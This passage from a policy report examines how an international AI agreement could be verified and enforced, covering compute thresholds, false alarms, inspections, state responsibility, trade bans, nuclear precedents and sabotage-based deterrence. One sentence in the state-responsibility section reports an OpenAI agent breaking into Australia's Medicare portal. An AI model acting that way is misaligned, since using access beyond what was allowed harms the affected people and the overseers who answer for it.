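People can reveal what meters can't measure, such as a project's purpose or the address of a hidden site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each member of a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 members and 10% with ten. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff. Whistleblowers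 are therefore a better safeguard against a national programme than against a small team.

Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and treat retaliation as a breach of the agreement. They also mention rewards, which other governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country. A researcher's own government could supervise interviews with the researcher to prevent misconduct, though its presence might also discourage honest answers.

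Intelligence agencies can seek the same information without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues count them as a separate layer of verification and note that third parties find the agencies' evidence harder to check. This is a particular problem for small states, which might have to judge an accusation based on secret American or Chinese sources.

### What can sixteen chips do?

The MIRI draft draws its line at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the cluster performs

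16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵

operations a second. It needs about 18 days for 10²² FLOP and about five years for 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the same sixteen chips would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the banned level. They assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100. On either estimate, an unmonitored cluster could pass the lower threshold within weeks but would take years to reach the banned level. The draft also forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Sixteen chups would reach that limit in ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions and in six months on the slower estimate.

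The next table applies the 40% assumption to clusters of other sizes and adds Scher and colleagues' view of how easily authorities could find them.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
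| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Challenging |

The threshold has to be this low because a cluster of 100 chips could complete a banned training run in less than ten months and might be hard to find. It would have to fall further as training methods improve.

A low threshold would cover far more sites. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors are interested in 1% of them, or 200,000 chips. Those chips could be in two frontier data centres of 100,000 each, or in 10,000 clusters of 20, many of them in universities, hospitals and banks. Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of sites by moving small clusters into larger data centres, where the owners could use them remotely. They point out that cloud customers already work this way. A hospital might still object to keeping patient records in somebody else's building.

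Small developers also carry out many more training runs. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, which a university department could afford. Under the draft's text, the department would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site. The commentary describes a duty to report such runs without waiting for approval. Small countries would find that much easier to accept, but inspectors would have less chance to stop a dangerous run before it began.

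### Five hundred false alarms

More sites also mean more mistaken accusations. In this hypothetical example, a monitoring system flags 95% of the sites that break the rules and 5% of those that don't.

| | Small clusters | Frontier data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10,000 | 100 |
| Sites breaking the rules | 10 | 1 |
| Correct alarms, on average | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| False alarms, on average | about 500 | about 5 |
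| Share of alarms that are correct | 2% | 16% |

Inspectors could visit all of the roughly six flagged frontier sites. To find nine or ten violators among small clusters, they would also have to visit about 500 innocent owners. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but violators are rarer among the small clusters.

A second check on the flagged sites would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about nine violators and 25 innocent owners would still be flagged, so 27% of the alarms would be correct. But real checks often make the same errors. For example, a physics laboratory that uses its chips around the clock may look suspicious in both power readings and network data for the same reason.

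Inspectors should therefore respond to a single alarm by asking questions before making accusations. Under the MIRI draft, a government that hears a concern from another member has five days to clarify the matter. Most owners could probably explain the alarm with invoices, job records or a short visit. An owner's refusal would be a better reason for closer inspection than the original alarm.

### What hardware checks miss

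Research into better training methods may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. They therefore propose restricting such research and verifying the restrictions by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitoring where former AI researchers work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Governments might be able to keep in touch with the companies' technical staff, but an important idea could easily come from someone in the larger group of conference attendees.

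Adapting a published model takes too little computation for a threshold to catch. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on another 10 million word fragments takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three hours on one chip. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training could prevent large improvements to existing models, but not small changes to those with public weights, such as training them to stop refusing requests.

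Monitoring built into new chips would also not cover existing ones. Scher and colleagues want governments to find those through sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and, if necessary, police investigations. But under their draft, groups of up to 16 chips could stay where they are, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to detect people assembling larger clusters from loose chips.

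Training models across several sites makes these small groups more important. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly train a large model, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites even if the rule applies to frontier models.

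### Who would inspect in a country without experts?

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Visiting 10,000 small clusters once a year would be a much larger job. If each visit took three inspectors one week and each inspector worked 40 weeks a year, the visits would require 750 inspectors who understood both data centres and AI. Stationing two inspectors at each of 100 frontier data centres would require 200.

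Few small states could supply even a handful of such people, but much of the work doesn't need them. With some training, local officials could count chips, check seals and compare invoices. A shared international team could do the harder parts, such as reading chip logs and re-running samples of training. Local officials should join its visits so that the host state learns the methods and can dispute a mistaken finding.

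This team could come from the network of national AI institutes, but the network's staff specialise in testing models, so it would also have to hire hardware engineers. Another possibility is the International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues, which would monitor companies at a small country's request. Cloud companies could supply records, but they shouldn't inspect their own customers without supervision, because they would lose business if they reported a customer.

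Countries could also review one another's supervision, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for money laundering. This suits states with only a few data centres, and Ansari notes that it requires no formal treaty. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate inspections there, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

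### Secrets and civil liberties

Inspection is a greater risk for a start-up than for Google, because a single training method may account for most of the start-up's value. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and would log their access to training data. Both the government being inspected and the government that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. Military sites could rely more on automated equipment and admit fewer foreigners.

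None of this stops inspectors from remembering a developer's good ideas. A treaty could add criminal penalties for leaks, which IAEA staff already face, and bar inspectors from working for a competitor for some years. It could also limit inspectors to the information they need to check compliance. If the rule limits the size of a training run, they need to know how much computation the run used, but seldom why the developer chose its data.

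Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are in fundamental tension. The severity of that tension depends largely on the cluster size at which a rule applies. A rule for clusters of thousands of chips affects mostly large companies and governments, and Baker and colleagues chose that scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. If the rule starts at 17 chips, it affects small businesses and research groups, and a corrupt government could use the chip register to find out which of its critics had computing power.

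American law on chemical weapons inspections requires officials to get a warrant if a site's owner doesn't consent, and an AI agreement could include the same protection. It could also set a date for deleting customer records and forbid their use for tax collection or immigration enforcement. Some monitoring devices could also switch chips off, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

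Researchers also need protection. They should be able to bring a lawyer to interviews and refuse lie detector tests, which Baker and colleagues warn are open to abuse. The MIRI draft suggests monitoring the whereabouts of former AI researchers, which is harder to defend because most of them will have broken no rule. A regime that limited only large training runs could do without this monitoring, but it would then have little chance of detecting a discovery that made smaller runs dangerous.

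## How could the rules be enforced against those who refuse or cheat?

An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster achieves little if its owner comes out ahead anyway. A penalty deters cheating when

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the authorities detect a violation and punish it, L is what the punishment costs the cheater, and G is the gain from cheating. The lowest chance of punishment that still deters is therefore about G / L.

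### What does each kind of actor stand to lose?

For a hypothetical firm with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the EU's 3% cap limits the fine to $1.5 billion. If the firm can earn an extra $300 million by skipping tests and releasing a model early, a 20% chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter it. If the gain is $1 billion, the chance has to be 67%, and if it is $2 billion, even a certain fine wouldn't deter it. If the EU also closed its market to the firm for a year, and this cost the firm another $2 billion, the total loss would rise to $3.5 billion, and a 57% chance of punishment would deter a $2 billion gain.

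A clandestine group often has no assets to fine, so the authorities can do better by threatening its suppliers with fines. A cloud company that earns $50,000 from a suspicious customer and risks a $1 million fine should turn the customer away if the chance of the fine is above 5%. Resilience also helps, because attackers have less reason to attempt an attack that will do little damage.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In its example, which uses invented values, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 in an open race, which is where a country caught cheating ends up. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over pausing, while getting caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than succeeding, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that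 cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and the countries in the example would pay for less than twice as much.

Deterrence also gets harder as the pause goes on. Compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts at once and 5.7 months if it starts two years into the pause. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months.

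The penalty in this model is a renewed race, which is a poor threat against a small state. The United States and China would hardly abandon a pause because Switzerland had cheated. Governments must instead threaten a small state with another loss, such as chips or trade, and be willing to bear their share of the economic losses. Cutting off South Korea would deprive them of much of the world's advanced memory chips, so Seoul might not believe the threat.

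Negotiators can also write terms that make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that leaves every country with few unmonitored chips does well on this test, because a defector would have little to start with.

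### When does a state answer for a company on its territory?

In international law, a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the main exceptions are when the state gives private people governmental powers, directs or controls what they do, or later adopts their conduct as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after Iran's leaders endorsed it. In 1986 the court declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed, because the evidence did not show that it controlled the operations in question. By that standard, a state would not be responsible for a start-up's conduct merely because it supplied the company with money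 and chips or owned shares in it, as Seoul may do with its planned frontier company.

A state can still be at fault for failing to act. Under the duty of due diligence, it must take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states. An arbitration that ended in 1941 required Canada to pay for damage that fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia did to land in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, without deciding who had laid them. A state that has made an adequate effort isn't liable merely because harm occurred.

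For AI, an adequate effort would probably require a state to know who operates the large clusters, give a regulator the power to stop a dangerous training run, investigate credible warnings and alert any country at risk. Courts would expect more of a rich state with a large data centre than of a poor one whose citizens rent chips abroad. To hold the United States responsible after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, Australia would have had to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger and did too little. That would have been difficult, since OpenAI itself did not record the breach until August. Each incident that companies disclose makes such a case easier to prove.

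Governments disagree about how far this duty applies online. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet accepted a specific binding rule of due diligence for cyberspace. The International Court cannot hear a case unless both states have consented to its jurisdiction. If no court can hear the case, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending obligations it owes to the other state. These must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. Australia could, for example, suspend a trade concession.

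A treaty could explicitly require governments to stop forbidden AI projects in their jurisdiction. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, members may not permit anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards superintelligence. A government that ignored a company's forbidden project would therefore be in breach itself, even if it had not helped.

### Trade bans and bad ratings

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Members stopped importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could avoid the bans by proving that it followed the rules. Taiwan, which could not join, complied on its own. Poorer members got ten extra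 years to comply and money from a common fund. Every UN member has now joined.

Members treated violators more gently. When Russia said it could not meet its 1996 deadline, they restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Production had stopped by the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

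A similar ban could keep uncertified AI services out of members' markets, but it would be harder to apply to goods made with AI. The protocol's members considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Breaches would also be harder to detect. Air samples revealed the illegal emissions in China, but they could not reveal a training run. And companies had developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance will not accept a weaker model.

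The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty and imposes no fines. It reviews countries' laws and how well they work, then puts weak performers on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks do much of the punishing by making extra checks on customers from listed countries or avoiding those customers altogether. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

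Many countries have changed their laws to get off the list. Pakistan got off in 2022, after four years, and the United Arab Emirates in 2024, after two. But the task force has found in its own reviews that countries are much better at passing laws than at making them work. Years on the black list have also not changed the policies of Iran or North Korea.

This method could suit smaller states that host data centres. Chip suppliers, lenders and insurers could use a published rating of how well each government supervises its developers to decide where to take more care, and the ratings could start without a treaty. But a developer that already has its chips can ignore a bad rating for some time, whereas a country needs banks every day. Ratings can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks have dropped customers from whole countries because checking them individually was too expensive,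 and a cloud provider might treat universities in a badly rated country the same way.

### What happened when states broke nuclear rules

Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s, although part of it was at a site they regularly visited. They uncovered it after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and dismantled it under a Security Council mandate. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger inspection agreement. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, even though IAEA inspectors had reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

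Detection worked in North Korea, where samples that inspectors took in 1992 showed it had separated more plutonium than it declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor in return for aid, and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after that deal collapsed. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea still has dozens of warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

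Iran hid an enrichment plant until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. UN sanctions followed from 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran enriched uranium far beyond the limits. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where its most enriched uranium was.

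Punishment was therefore slow or never came. Fourteen years passed between the North Korean samples and the country's first nuclear test. In Gan's example, other countries have at most a year to respond to a secret AI programme. Members of an AI agreement would need to settle the penalties in advance, because a Security Council debate could easily last longer than the training run. The Iranian case also shows that a country may lose its reward for complying when another government changes its policy.

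### The Khan network

States were also slow to stop a private supplier, A. Q. Khan. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology abroad. To supply Libya, his associates ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, managed the trade from Dubai, and used engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa. The Malaysian company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

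American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network before inspectors knew much about it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan pardoned him the next day, kept him under house arrest for five years and never let foreign investigators question him. Several associates received suspended sentences or served only a few years in prison.

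Such penalties were too light to deter a business that had reportedly earned about $100 million from Libya. They were light partly because each country saw only part of the trade, which can look legal on its own. Chip smugglers also spread their trade across countries, as the Megaspeed investigation illustrates. For AI, a shared case file and an agreement on who prosecutes would probably do more than another set of export rules.

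Khan's customers also needed years to turn their purchases into a weapon, and Libya never managed it. Someone who buys stolen model weights can run them the same day, with much less skill. Investigators later found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to the network's Swiss members. Switzerland destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure they were the only copies, and stolen weights would pose the same problem.

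### Cutting off, seizing and destroying

Refusing supplies is the mildest form of coercion. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI agreement, would deny non-members any AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence. Existing clusters would keep working, as with the Secure Chips Agreement. A data centre with 50,000 chips would still have 45,000 working after a year without spare parts, even if a tenth of them failed in that time.

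Broader sanctions can hurt the government as well as the developer. In the best-known survey of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 episodes at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the sanctions sought only a modest policy change. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Sanctions might persuade a state to admit inspectors, a modest change, but they look much less promising against a government that thinks its survival depends on AI.

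One way to enforce the rules is interdiction, which means stopping goods in transit. More than 100 states have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which they cooperate to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The initiative gives them no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas, so they usually need consent from the country where the ship is registered. A similar arrangement for chips would help only if states had good intelligence, because a thousand H100s in servers weigh about 16 tonnes and fit in one cargo plane among ordinary electronics. Inspecting cargo would not stop model weights from being sent across borders over the internet.

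Article XII of the MIRI draft goes furthest. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The member must first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is no time. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards.

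MIRI argues that states which understood the danger might attack anyway, and that written conditions, inspections and milder penalties make an attack less likely. But members can't sign away the rights of a country that never joined. As Carayannis and Draper note, the UN Charter bars states from threatening or using force, except in self-defence or in measures that the Security Council endorses. Claiming self-defence against a training run would stretch that exception a long way. Israel made a similar claim when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the bombing led Iraq to start a larger and more secret weapons programme.

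### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals know this, so they spy on its projects.
3. If a project comes too close, they sabotage it, starting with covert interference, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.
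4. Each state expects this and avoids the most threatening kinds of research.

Here a state threatens to strike before a rival's AI project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear work, and American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea.

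Sabotage may be too small a penalty to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. If a project costs $200 billion and success would be worth $2 trillion, rivals would have to stop it more than 90% of the time to make starting it a bad bet. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is useful even against a state that carries on, because that state would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less alarming methods.

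Misidentification is a more serious worry. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips, just as DeepSeek's R1 surprised many American officials. Fear of missing something pushes both sides to strike early, and spying can look like theft. Even accurate intelligence agencies would eventually make mistakes. If they assessed ten projects a year, with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 87%.

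Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They want states to reduce them through inspections, regular talks and a clear escalation ladder. Their main red line is fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years after that, which would leave enough time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies this as a key assumption, since deterrence requires a stage of progress that rivals can observe and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without any inspections would also be prone to error, but a government that has prepared sabotage and announced its willingness to use it can turn an error into an attack much faster.

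The danger of escalation grows if developers protect themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects are hardened against cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missiles left. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with the need to protect model weights from theft, since much of the security that keeps out a criminal gang also keeps out a foreign intelligence service. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead favour making the AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict over it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

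Sabotaging a data centre would be easier in a smaller state, which could do less to retaliate. But the data centre might belong to an American company and serve hospitals in several countries. A group running a downloaded model on a few machines would have no data centre to sabotage.

### Who escapes punishment?

Almost every penalty works best against weak states. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not put it on its black or grey list despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each block an inspection or a finding that its own military operation had been unjustified.

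Powerful states can protect their companies too. In September 2025 the EU fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. Smaller governments are less able to withstand such pressure. In 2007 the World Trade Organization authorised Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year, after the US illegally shut out Antiguan online gambling companies. That amount hardly matters to an economy the size of America's, and the dispute was still unsettled more than fifteen years later.

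Selective enforcement makes an agreement less attractive to join. Suppose that obeying the rules costs a small state c, that the safety it gains if the great powers also obey is worth b, and that it thinks they will do so with probability q. If it gains nothing when they cheat, it should join when

q × b > c

With b at 10 and c at 4, it should join only if it thinks the chance that the great powers will comply is above 40%. The great powers can threaten it with sanctions to change this calculation, but a government that joins under pressure has good reason to do only the minimum. It might pass the required law but give the regulator no staff, much as some countries have done to get off the money-laundering lists.

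Smaller states would have more reason to trust the rules if they helped to apply them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that people exposed to the dangers of military AI should have binding power over decisions instead of an advisory role. In a treaty, that could mean giving smaller states seats on the body that judges violations and denying the accused a vote. Members could also pay deposits in advance, in proportion to their GDP, and lose them if the body ruled against them. At 0.1% of GDP, the American deposit would be about $30 billion, and smaller members could collect from it without winning a trade war.

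Washington would probably refuse both ideas at present. A small state could still admit inspectors only as long as they also had access to American and Chinese data centres. If a great power shut the inspectors out, the small state would lose whatever safety the agreement had provided, but it would no longer have to follow rules that the great power had abandoned.
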